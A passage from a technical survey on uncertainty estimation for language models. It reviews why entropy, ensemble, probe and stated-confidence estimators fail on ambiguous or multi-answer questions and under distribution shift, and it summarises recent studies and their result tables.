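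| Ensembles with mutual information | Answer distributions from several models | Models disagree where they lack knowledge | Mainly shift, when all members share a gap or an outdated fact |
| Mahalanobis and density scores | Hidden states and a reference set | The model errs on unfamiliar inputs | Both: familiar questions can be ambiguous, and answers can change while questions stay familiar |

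## Checking the estimator on ambiguous questions

Most published rankings of uncertainty estimators come from datasets such as TriviaQA, whose trivia questions each have one recorded answer. A good rank there may not carry over to questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues proved that estimators that measure how widely a model's answers spread do well on single-answer questions because there is only one right answer, so the guarantee doesn't extend to questions with several.

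### What one right answer guarantees

With one right answer, epistemic uncertainty is −log p(correct answer), and the entropy of p limits how small it can be. High entropy means that no answer has a very high probability, and that includes the right one. Let α be the highest probability any answer can have when there are K possible answers and the entropy is at least δ. Then:

epistemic uncertainty ≥ −log α

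The most spread-out distribution with a peak of α divides the remaining probability evenly among the other answers, so α is the solution of:

−α log α − (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(K − 1)) = δ

In the earlier example of Australia's capital, the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, for an entropy of 0.90. With three possible answers, α is about 0.64, so the error is at least 0.44 whichever city is the capital. The capital is Canberra, so the actual error is 0.51.

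Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, since a model can be nearly certain of a wrong answer. For thresholds δ up to log 2, an entropy of at most δ means that some answer has at least probability γ, where −γ log γ − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ) = δ. If that answer is right, the error is at most −log γ. If it is wrong, the right answer has at most probability 1 − γ, and the error is at least −log(1 − γ). A model whose average loss L is small cannot make many such expensive mistakes:

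Pr(error ≤ −log γ, given H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × Pr(H(p) ≤ δ))

Suppose the threshold is 0.325, which makes γ 0.9 and the loss on a confident mistake at least 2.30. If the average loss is 0.3 and 70 percent of questions fall below the threshold, the model's top answer is right for at least 81 percent of those questions. With an average loss of 1, the guarantee drops to 38 percent, so how much reassurance low entropy gives depends on how accurate the model is on the questions people ask it.

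Similar reasoning applies to ensembles. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, since it equals that entropy minus the members' average entropy. High mutual information therefore implies high entropy, which implies a large error. If the members are accurate, their entropies are close to zero, so mutual information nearly equals the entropy of the averaged prediction. The low-entropy guarantee then also holds approximately for mutual information.

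### Why the guarantees fail with several right answers

Both guarantees hold only if p* puts all its probability on one answer. Otherwise, high entropy may mean that the model has matched a spread-out p* perfectly, and low entropy may mean that it has left out valid answers, like the imaginary model that nearly always named Elsa.

A better formula cannot fix this if its only input is p. Tomov and colleagues prove this by constructing two possible true distributions p* for any p. In the first, p* equals p, so the error is zero. In the second, p* puts all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p. That answer has probability at most 1/K under p, so the error is at least log K. If p assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the error is 0 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, but any score computed from p is the same in both.

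The proof shows only that such pairs can exist. If they are rare in real questions, entropy could still rank errors well on average, so the size of the problem has to be measured. The proof also does not cover scores that use information beyond p, such as hidden states or the model's stated confidence.

Ambiguity would also be harmless if its extent were known. If K answers are all equally likely, the error is −log K − (1/K) Σ log p(y), which can be computed from p. Low entropy would then be a warning sign, because the model should spread its probability across the K answers. In practice, the number of answers to a question is rarely known, so high entropy could be either good or bad.

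Mutual information can still mislead, even though it compares several models' distributions. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their mutual information is log 3, the maximum. But if the three answers are equally common in p*, the averaged prediction matches p* exactly and its error is zero. This counterexample applies to a system that relies on the average. The disagreement is still informative if the system shows one member's answer, because each model on its own is badly wrong about the distribution.

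Agreement among ensemble members can also mislead, because it hides any mistake they all share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the members' average error into a visible part, which pooling their predictions removes, and a hidden part, which remains.

They also found that disagreement reveals a larger share of the error in larger models. According to their fitted curves for the Pythia family of open models, a tenfold increase in size reduces the error visible through disagreement to 63 percent of its previous level and the hidden error to 52 percent. These figures are for predicting the next token in web text, not for whole answers grouped by meaning, and they depend on an estimate of how unpredictable the text is. A separate check, which used a reference model to estimate the error, showed similar trends.

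### Measuring the failure against counted answers

Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p* to measure the failure. They started from the existing datasets MAQA, whose questions have several right answers, and AmbigQA, whose questions often have several readings. They used GPT-4.1-mini to reword each question so that it called for a single answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

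They then searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those that contained both a keyword from the question and one of the valid answers. Because "Steve Jobs" and "Apple" can appear together in a passage that doesn't mention who founded the company, they used a language model to check whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, this gave 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which correspond to probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They discarded questions where at least one valid answer had no supporting passages, which left 468 from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The average entropy of p* was 1.11 for MAQA and 0.64 for AmbigQA.

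The experiment covered six models: the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen 2.5-14B. The instruct versions have further training to follow instructions. For each question, the experiment estimated p by sampling 30 answers and grouping them by meaning. The table gives the lowest and highest concordance across the six models between each uncertainty score and the error, KL(p* || p). A concordance of 0.5 is chance level.

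| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR (weights tokens and samples by relevance) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.58–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
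| Mutual information, three-model ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On Llama 3.1-8B, semantic entropy falls from 0.80 on TriviaQA to 0.52 on MAQA. Mutual information, among the best estimators on TriviaQA, performs at chance on MAQA for both the base and the instruct ensemble. Iterative prompting, which tests whether a wrong answer placed in the prompt changes the model's reply, was designed for questions with several answers but does little better than semantic entropy. The probes' scores drop less, partly because they start lower. The probes also had the advantage of being trained to predict the error itself on other questions from the same dataset.

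The estimators are closer to chance on the full ranking than on a coarse split. When the task was only to separate errors above log 2 from smaller ones on Gemma 3-12B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA, 0.56 on MAQA and 0.75 on AmbigQA. A neural-network probe trained for that task reached 0.83, 0.69 and 0.69, respectively. Tomov and colleagues attribute the higher AmbigQA results largely to that dataset's many nearly unambiguous questions.

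Every estimator did worse on more ambiguous questions, as measured by the entropy of p*. On the most ambiguous ones, many estimators had a concordance below 0.5, most clearly the ensemble and the measures of agreement, so a higher score tended to go with a smaller error. The case of equally likely answers predicts this, because a model that should spread its probability over many answers makes a larger error when it concentrates on one. A team that used one of these estimators to withhold the highest-scoring answers to such questions would tend to discard those for which the model's distribution was most accurate.

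Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models have often not learned any valid answer, so their guesses vary widely and high entropy reflects error. Larger models have learned more of the valid answers, so their high entropy increasingly reflects the question's ambiguity. A team that switches to a larger model could therefore see better results on a benchmark like TriviaQA while its uncertainty scores become less useful on ambiguous questions.

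Instruct models gave the same answer nearly every time to most ambiguous questions, so their entropy was close to zero and their average error was larger than the base models'. Consistency can't be used to tell what a model knows from what it doesn't if the model always repeats itself. This also hurt semantic entropy on TriviaQA, where its score fell from 0.87 with the base version of Qwen 2.5-14B to 0.73 with the instruct version.

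### How much depends on the counts

These results depend on Wikipedia counts as a stand-in for p*, but the models' training data include much more than Wikipedia. Tomov and colleagues recounted the facts in two larger collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile. On MAQA, semantic entropy on Gemma 3-12B had a concordance of 0.55 with the Wikipedia counts, 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile. On AmbigQA, the figures were 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60. The choice of collection therefore makes little difference, although the Pile version had only 120 MAQA questions and neither recount checked that the counted passages stated the fact.

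The counts are also small, averaging 115 on MAQA and 56 on AmbigQA, so the proportions are noisy. To allow for this, Tomov and colleagues replaced each p* with a range of distributions consistent with the counts. Treating the counts as weak evidence lowered semantic entropy's concordance from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA, which they take as support for their findings. This test is less convincing than the recounts because noise in p* would lower the concordance of even a perfect estimator. Noisy counts may therefore still cause part of the original decline.

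The more basic objection, that text frequency may be the wrong target, is harder to answer with data. Tomov and colleagues show that models answer more accurately when a fact appears more often in text, and they cite earlier work in which models' answer probabilities correlated with these counts. These findings support using the counts to measure what a model could have learned, but not what is true.

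The error calculation gives a valid answer a probability of 0.01 in p if it never appears among the 30 samples. A missing answer with a true probability of 0.35 then adds 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.01), or 1.24, to the error. A large part of the measured error may therefore depend on whether the model gave every valid answer at least once.

Finally, TriviaQA and MAQA differ in more than ambiguity, and some TriviaQA questions are ambiguous too. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate the share at about 16 percent. Those questions may make the estimators look better than they are. If the dataset records only one of several valid answers, a model that spreads its probability across those answers has both high entropy and a large measured error, so the two appear to agree.

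### Grading answers without a reference distribution

Grading each answer as right or wrong avoids the objections to corpus counts. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did this, accepting any valid answer as correct, and compared error rates with semantic entropy. The error rate rose strongly with entropy on questions with little ambiguity, but was similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones. For example, both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers to the question of what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, so a model that alternates between them has high entropy but makes no errors.

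Tomov and colleagues also cite a contrary result. Yang and colleagues, who created MAQA, found that entropy and agreement among responses remained reliable when questions had several answers, although other scores deteriorated. Tomov and colleagues point out that Yang's team asked the model to list all the valid answers in one reply. This probably explains the difference. The full list is then the one right answer, so a model that knows it can repeat it each time, and disagreement again suggests missing knowledge. An estimator may therefore work for "List the essential components of the fire triangle" and fail for "Name one essential component of the fire triangle".

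### Three versions of the same question

The most controlled evidence comes from *Why Don't You Know?*, which keeps the subject of each question fixed and changes only the source of uncertainty. The researchers started from 592 MAQA questions, and GPT-5 wrote three versions of each:

- A single-answer version, such as a question about the Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region that India officially recognized in 2003. The answer is Dogri.
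- A multi-answer version that accepts any valid answer, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- An unclear version that leaves out something essential. The question about Dogri becomes one about the language of "that region", without naming the region.

Human annotators then accepted, edited or rejected every question, which left 539 complete triplets. The unclear versions were the hardest to write, and annotators edited 218 of them.

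Five models answered the questions: Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 3-12B, Qwen 2.5-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on at least 98 percent of a sample of each type. For an unclear question, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as correct. The researchers tested 16 estimators in four settings. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for eight of them, averaged over the five models.

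| Estimator | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and unclear | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
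| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Number of groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

On average, all 16 estimators do best on single-answer questions. Semantic density ranks first on those questions but only tenth when all three types are mixed, behind sequence probability, which needs no extra samples. An estimator that leads on an ordinary benchmark can therefore lose its advantage in use. The scores still stay well above zero, the value for random order, so the estimators remain useful, though much less so.

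This failure is milder than the one on MAQA with counted answers, partly because any valid answer is scored as correct here, even when p matches p* poorly. The triplet results are therefore more useful to someone who wants one valid answer, and the counted-answer results to someone who needs the probabilities.

On Llama 3.1-8B, 4 of the 16 estimators scored slightly higher on multi-answer questions than on single-answer ones, and on Qwen 2.5-14B, 7 did, by at most 0.064. All 16 scored lower on the other three models. The contrast is clearest for semantic entropy, which rose from 0.611 to 0.640 on Llama 3.1-8B but fell from 0.743 to 0.237 on Llama 3.3-70B.

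The researchers suggest that a smaller model may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while a larger one has learned several and varies its answers. This fits the Gemma results on MAQA, though neither experiment directly measured how many valid answers each model had learned.

Stated confidence varied most between models. On GPT-4.1 its ratio was 0.855 for single-answer questions, far above every other estimator's, but 0.295 for multi-answer questions. On Llama 3.3-70B it fell from 0.764 to 0.076. GPT-4.1, the strongest model, gave only 28 wrong answers to the single-answer questions and 44 to the multi-answer ones, so a few answers can change its ratio noticeably.

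The researchers repeated the test on two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models do not provide token probabilities, so the researchers could test only five estimators, four measures of agreement and one of stated confidence. All five again did best on single-answer questions. On GPT-5.4, the score for eccentricity fell from 0.745 on single-answer questions to 0.392 on multi-answer ones. On GPT-5.6, the score for the number of groups fell from 0.340 to −0.029, slightly worse than random.

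Stated confidence held up better on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 than it had on GPT-4.1. With all three question types mixed, it was the best of the five estimators on both newer models, though it fell from 0.625 to 0.542 on GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.422 on GPT-5.6. Stronger models may therefore be better at judging whether an answer is acceptable, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and nobody could test the estimators that need token probabilities.

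### Why some scores rise and others fall

Multi-answer and unclear questions both reduce the prediction rejection ratio, but they shift uncertainty scores in opposite directions. Multi-answer questions raise the scores of correct answers. If a model divides its probability evenly among N valid answers, each has probability 1/N and a sequence-probability score of log N. With five valid answers, the score is 1.61, the same as when the model assigns 20 percent probability to its answer to a single-answer question.

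Uncertainty scores based on agreement between samples also rise, because valid answers that differ in meaning count as disagreement. Hybrid scores can compound the problem. With four equally likely valid answers, the sequence-probability score is 1.39, and three-quarters of the samples differ from the answer shown. CoCoA multiplies the two and returns 1.04, whereas it would return zero if the model were certain of a single answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap more when questions have several valid answers, so a threshold that catches the errors also rejects more correct answers.

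Ambiguous questions have the reverse effect because the models answer only one reading. Suppose two readings are equally likely and the model gives 95 percent of its probability to the answer for one of them. The entropy of p is 0.20, which suggests confidence, but the divergence from p* is 0.83. In the experiment, uncertainty scores for ambiguous questions were lower than those for wrong answers to clear ones. A threshold set to catch ordinary mistakes would therefore miss many of these answers.

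The models hardly ever asked what an unclear question meant. Llama 3.1-8B did so for 3.5 percent of these questions, Qwen 2.5-14B for 0.7 percent, and the other three never did. The prompt told them to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages questions, so these rates are poor evidence of how often a chatbot would ask for clarification in normal conversation. The finding about the answers' confidence is stronger, and it applies directly to systems that require similarly short answers.

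The setting that mixes single-answer and unclear questions also measures something slightly different for each model. GPT-4.1 made 28 mistakes on the single-answer questions and answered all 539 unclear ones, each of which counted as an error, so its ratio mostly reflects how well an estimator separates unclear questions from clear ones. Stated confidence did this best for Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-14B, scoring about 0.53 on each, but it scored only 0.305 on GPT-4.1. Some models can apparently detect that a question is incomplete even while they answer it, and a team would have to test its own model to see whether it can.

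### Why spread-out distributions are harder to learn

Ambiguity does more than confuse the estimator, since it also tends to make the model's distribution less accurate. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, argue that the more possible continuations a context has, the harder its distribution is to learn. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch". Their theory concerns a model's last layer, which turns an embedding (a list of h numbers that represents the context) into probabilities for a vocabulary of d tokens. It assumes that k of those tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible. They identify four causes:

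- **Capacity.** The number of contexts that the layer can store is proportional to hd/k. Learning ten continuations is like learning ten separate facts, so a layer with room for a million one-token contexts has room for roughly 100,000 ten-token ones.
- **Embedding size.** To represent every possible set of k tokens exactly, h must be at least 2k, and more if the embeddings are imperfect. This limit is generous for short factual answers. The largest model in their tests has 5,120 numbers per embedding, so in the ideal case it binds only above 2,560 tokens.
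- **Training steps.** Each valid token appears less often when there are more of them, so the error initially falls at a rate of 1/k. Late in training the error is about k/t after t steps, which makes it ten times larger for ten tokens than for one.
- **Sampling noise.** The training text shows only one continuation at a time, never the full distribution. This random variation adds an error that levels off at (k − 1)/4k, multiplied by the learning rate. The fraction is zero for one token, 0.125 for two and 0.225 for ten.

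Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on generated text, where the true probabilities are known. The probability of each word depended only on the previous two, using frequencies from a collection of children's stories. They trained small transformers on about 100 million words of this text. Among contexts that appeared equally often, those with more possible next words had larger errors. More parameters and longer training reduced errors about equally in all contexts. Larger embeddings, or training on the full distribution instead of single samples, mainly reduced errors in the ambiguous contexts, as the theory predicts. The initial slow phase did not appear, perhaps because even the shortest training run had already passed it.

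Real text has no known p*, so the researchers approximated it with the predictions of a larger model, OLMo-2 13B, and used these as the reference for a smaller one, OLMo-2 1B. They ran both open models, neither of which had any instruction training, on 100,000 passages of 512 tokens. They measured ambiguity as the exponential of the reference's entropy, which equals k when k tokens are equally likely. They estimated how common each context was by counting contexts with similar embeddings.

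Among contexts of a given frequency, the smaller model's predictions differed more from the reference in the more ambiguous ones. Ambiguity explained up to 37 percent of the variation in error (on logarithmic scales), or up to 68 percent when measured as the number of tokens to which the reference gave more than a negligible probability. The relationship was weaker for contexts of medium frequency.

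This evidence is less direct than the synthetic test because a gap between two models is not the same as an error about the world, and the frequency estimate is unreliable for rare contexts. On the synthetic text, the estimate's rank correlation with true frequency was 0.92 when common contexts dominated but only 0.24 when every distinct context counted equally. Rare contexts can also be easy to predict. Both models made almost identical predictions for many of them, and in 61 percent of those cases the model could have copied the next token from earlier in the passage, compared with 11 percent elsewhere.

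The theory also defines ambiguity over tokens rather than meanings. It counts "Paris" and "The capital" as ambiguity even when they begin the same answer, whereas semantic entropy would group the complete sentences together. Nobody has yet shown that the same problems arise in a choice between three drugs, although the model makes that choice through its token probabilities.

The direction of the error also seems to depend on the stage of training. In the synthetic test, the models gave some probability to impossible words, so their distributions had too much entropy, whereas the instruct models that Tomov and colleagues tested had too little. So neither high nor low entropy reliably indicates that p differs from p*.

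If ambiguous questions tend to have both higher entropy and larger errors, an estimator can rank errors better than chance on a dataset that mixes ambiguous and unambiguous questions just by detecting ambiguity. This may help explain why several estimators did better on AmbigQA, which contains many nearly unambiguous questions, than on MAQA. An estimator that only detects ambiguity would still help little in deciding which of two equally ambiguous questions the model had answered badly.

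## Checking the estimator under distribution shift

A test must hold ambiguity fixed to isolate the effect of shift. Most of the experiments below do this by using questions with one recorded answer, or programs that either pass or fail their tests. If an uncertainty score gets worse under shift on these tasks, the main reason is not that they have several valid answers.

Researchers noticed the problem before large language models were common. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on pictures distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a model's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data, gave good calibration on ordinary pictures, but the calibration error grew with the distortion. On a text classifier, the correction barely raised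 uncertainty for newsgroups the model had never seen. Ensembles did best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit.

More training data doesn't reliably improve uncertainty estimates on shifted text. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, compared eight models on English, Danish and Finnish text and found that these estimates sometimes got worse as the training set grew.

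### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A developer can train a language model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from this training and whether it carries over to new subjects. They trained ten small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems they generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five datasets.

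Each dataset was split by topic, with about 90 percent of the questions used for training. For example, the medical models were trained on surgery, pharmacology and other subjects, then tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. The split also kept the models' accuracy similar on the training and test questions, so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the comparison.

For each question, they recorded two properties of the model's answer. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how strongly the probability concentrates on one option, whichever it is:

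output consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

where M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17, log 4 is 1.39, and the consistency is 0.88. If the favored option is right, the accuracy is 0.97, and if it is wrong, the accuracy is 0.01. The consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

The method added a linear probe at the end of the network and small adjustable weights inside it, and trained both to predict accuracy before the model answered. Before training, the confidence models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04 on average). After training, the probe's correlation with accuracy was 0.73. The comparison is a little uneven because the first figure uses stated confidence and the second uses the probe, but the improvement appeared for every model and dataset.

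A correlation of 0.73 on unseen topics is not enough to show successful transfer. A capable model is usually right when it is consistent, so a probe could correlate highly with accuracy by measuring consistency. On the medical test topics, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was high on many questions for which it nearly always chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

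Yax and colleagues suspected that the reason was the distance between the training and test data. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplication, and the training set included easy addition and harder multiplication, whereas the medical training data included nothing as close to ophthalmology. They therefore tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means that confidence correlates more strongly with accuracy than with consistency.

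| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic had learned how accurate they were at arithmetic. On other subjects, their confidence followed consistency instead.

The same pattern appears for individual questions. A separate model converted each question and its options into an embedding e of 1,024 numbers, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance from a test question to a training set is the average cosine distance to its 100 nearest training questions:

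d = (1/100) Σ (1 − cos(e, e′))

For each question, Yax and colleagues also computed how much further the confidence was from accuracy than from consistency:

Δe = |accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

Across 38,581 test questions and the five training sets, Δe rose with distance after averaging over all models and training runs, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in Δe, which is enough to show a trend but too little to predict which signal a given question will produce.

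The order of learning fits this account. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training and came to match accuracy on the training questions later. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the match with accuracy never extended to the test topics.

A probe at the end of the network might simply read off the output probabilities, from which consistency can be calculated. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on the academic and medical questions, so the consistency signal is present well before the output. On arithmetic, confidence largely stopped following accuracy. Most of the relation to distance also disappeared, and the correlation between distance and Δe fell to 0.07.

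Yax and colleagues conclude that consistency is the signal that transfers. A model has access to how concentrated its beliefs are on any subject, but no direct access to whether they are true, and a false belief can be as concentrated as a true one. They compare the ability to track accuracy to the knowledge of an outside observer, which comes from seeing how the model performs on particular topics and is of little use on others. If they are right, no amount of this training will reveal errors that a model makes consistently in an unfamiliar field.

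The study covers only small models with compressed weights, answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and it measures distance with a single embedding model. Larger models that reason before answering may provide other signals. For the models tested, a trained confidence score in a new field is best understood as a lower-compute substitute for sampling several answers. Like sampling, it is weak at detecting errors that the model repeats, and it would probably also assign lower confidence to questions with several right answers. A random split of the questions would hide this behavior, because nearly every test question would have close neighbors in the training set.

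### Probes and density scores on new datasets

Earlier studies disagreed about whether probes still work when the data change, partly because each study used a different change. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes under standardized conditions. They kept the test sets and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed, and made the training data progressively less similar to the test data. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Llama 3.1-8B, averaged over three short-answer datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA).

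| Estimator | Same dataset | Mix of other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Probe on attention (one layer) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Probe on Mahalanobis distances | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
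| Mahalanobis probe with sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Several probes beat sequence probability when they are trained on the same dataset they are tested on. When the training data are a mix of other datasets, only the combination of Mahalanobis distances and sequence probability still beats it, by 0.02. That combination does worse than random order when the training data come from a single other question-answering dataset. On Gemma 2-9B, no trained estimator beat sequence probability under any shift.

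The bottom row is constant because sequence probability has no training data of its own and the language model answers the same test questions in every column. Only the probe's training set changes. The row shows that an untrained score avoids one source of shift, but not that sequence probability would perform as well on questions unfamiliar to the language model itself.

The choice of layer and tokens affects a probe's score much more on new data than on familiar data. In a smaller set of tests with both models, probes on a middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 under shift, while probes on the last layer scored 0.52 and 0.06. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens of the answer scored about the same as using the last token on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57), but much better after training on another task (0.25 against 0.09). A team that tunes a probe only on its own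 dataset cannot detect these differences under shift.

The hidden states still contain information about errors after the data shift. Linear probes work reasonably well when Stacey and colleagues train and test them on each dataset separately. But the direction in which right and wrong answers differ changes between datasets, so a boundary learned on one is in the wrong place for another.

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for long answers. On summaries and long medical answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 under shift. Sequence probability scored −0.01, so it could not serve as a fallback. The failure depends partly on the grader. These figures use AlignScore, a small model that checks whether an answer agrees with a reference text. When a language model graded the answers instead, the same probe scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on long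 answers under shift, and about 0.45 instead of about 0.33 on short answers to another task.

The degrees of shift also combine several changes. A new task usually differs in subject, answer length and difficulty, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Probes on computer code

Code allows a cleaner test, because the programming language can change while the problem stays the same. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) had two models write programs and then judge, Yes or No, whether each program was correct. The estimators predicted whether that judgment was right. They were trained on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested on different problems in one of the other two languages.

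For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUROC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the language changed, while the AUROC of the probability the model assigned to its own verdict stayed at 0.64. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.67, while that of the verdict's probability stayed at about 0.54. The verdict's probability, which needs no training, was stable mainly because its AUROC was already low, and the probe was still the better choice after the shift. A small drop between familiar and shifted data is therefore not enough to recommend an estimator.

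Changing the benchmark hurt performance more. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench tasks use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder on BigCodeBench, a probe trained on the same benchmark scored 0.64, but one trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The verdict's probability scored 0.55.

One kind of probe held up across languages. Campos and colleagues first searched the hidden state for six directions that control the verdict. They copied the contents of those directions from one program's run into another's, adjusting the directions until the second run produced the first one's verdict. They then trained a probe on those six numbers alone. For Qwen3-Coder, its score fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. Probes on six random directions scored 0.48 to 0.61 under the same shift, so the small number of inputs does not explain the gain. The advantage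 did not carry over to gpt-oss, where this probe's score fell from 0.71 to 0.65, slightly below the ordinary probe's.

These scores can also overstate how useful an estimator is for some purposes. AUROC compares any right verdict with any wrong one, including verdicts on different problems, so an estimator can do well just by recognizing hard problems. Among programs for the same problem, every trained estimator for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 after the change of language. The gap was larger for predictions of whether the program itself was correct, which scored 0.67 to 0.81 overall but 0.58 to 0.64 within a problem. Such an estimator can help a team decide which problems need proper testing, but it is much less useful for choosing the best of ten candidate programs.

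### Stated confidence in new subjects

Distribution shift can damage calibration even if it leaves the ranking of answers intact. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence for some answers and 60 percent for others, and is right at those rates on familiar questions. In a new subject, the rates fall to 50 percent and 20 percent, respectively. The more confident answers are still more likely to be right, but a system that accepts every answer given with 90 percent confidence now accepts as many wrong answers as right ones.

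Several studies in 2026 tried to train models to state confidence that stays reliable under distribution shift. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers improved accuracy but increased the calibration error on subjects outside the training data. Fine-tuning on better-scaled confidence statements reduced that error, but the resulting confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly in new subjects, with an AUROC of 0.61. A further round of reinforcement learning that also took confidence into account raised the AUROC above 0.71 for four of five methods. Tests on new subjects should report both calibration error and AUROC, because the two improved at different stages of training.

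*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on mathematics to state its confidence before and after it reasons. The improvement in calibration partly carried over to graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). Some competing methods predicted failures slightly better on these two datasets but had larger calibration errors. *CALIBER* treats a third dataset, SimpleQA, as a more extreme shift that needs separate interpretation.

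*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports more favorable results. It trains a companion model to estimate confidence, using material from several stages of the main model's training. After learning from mathematical reasoning, the companion remained well calibrated on factual questions, where stated confidence, token probability and P(True) were all overconfident. It outperformed competing methods by a wider margin on factual questions than on mathematics.

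*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence using agreement instead of labelled answers. When the language of the questions changed, the method's expected calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that takes token probabilities as input was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities on new kinds of mathematics. The paper suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement varies between datasets.

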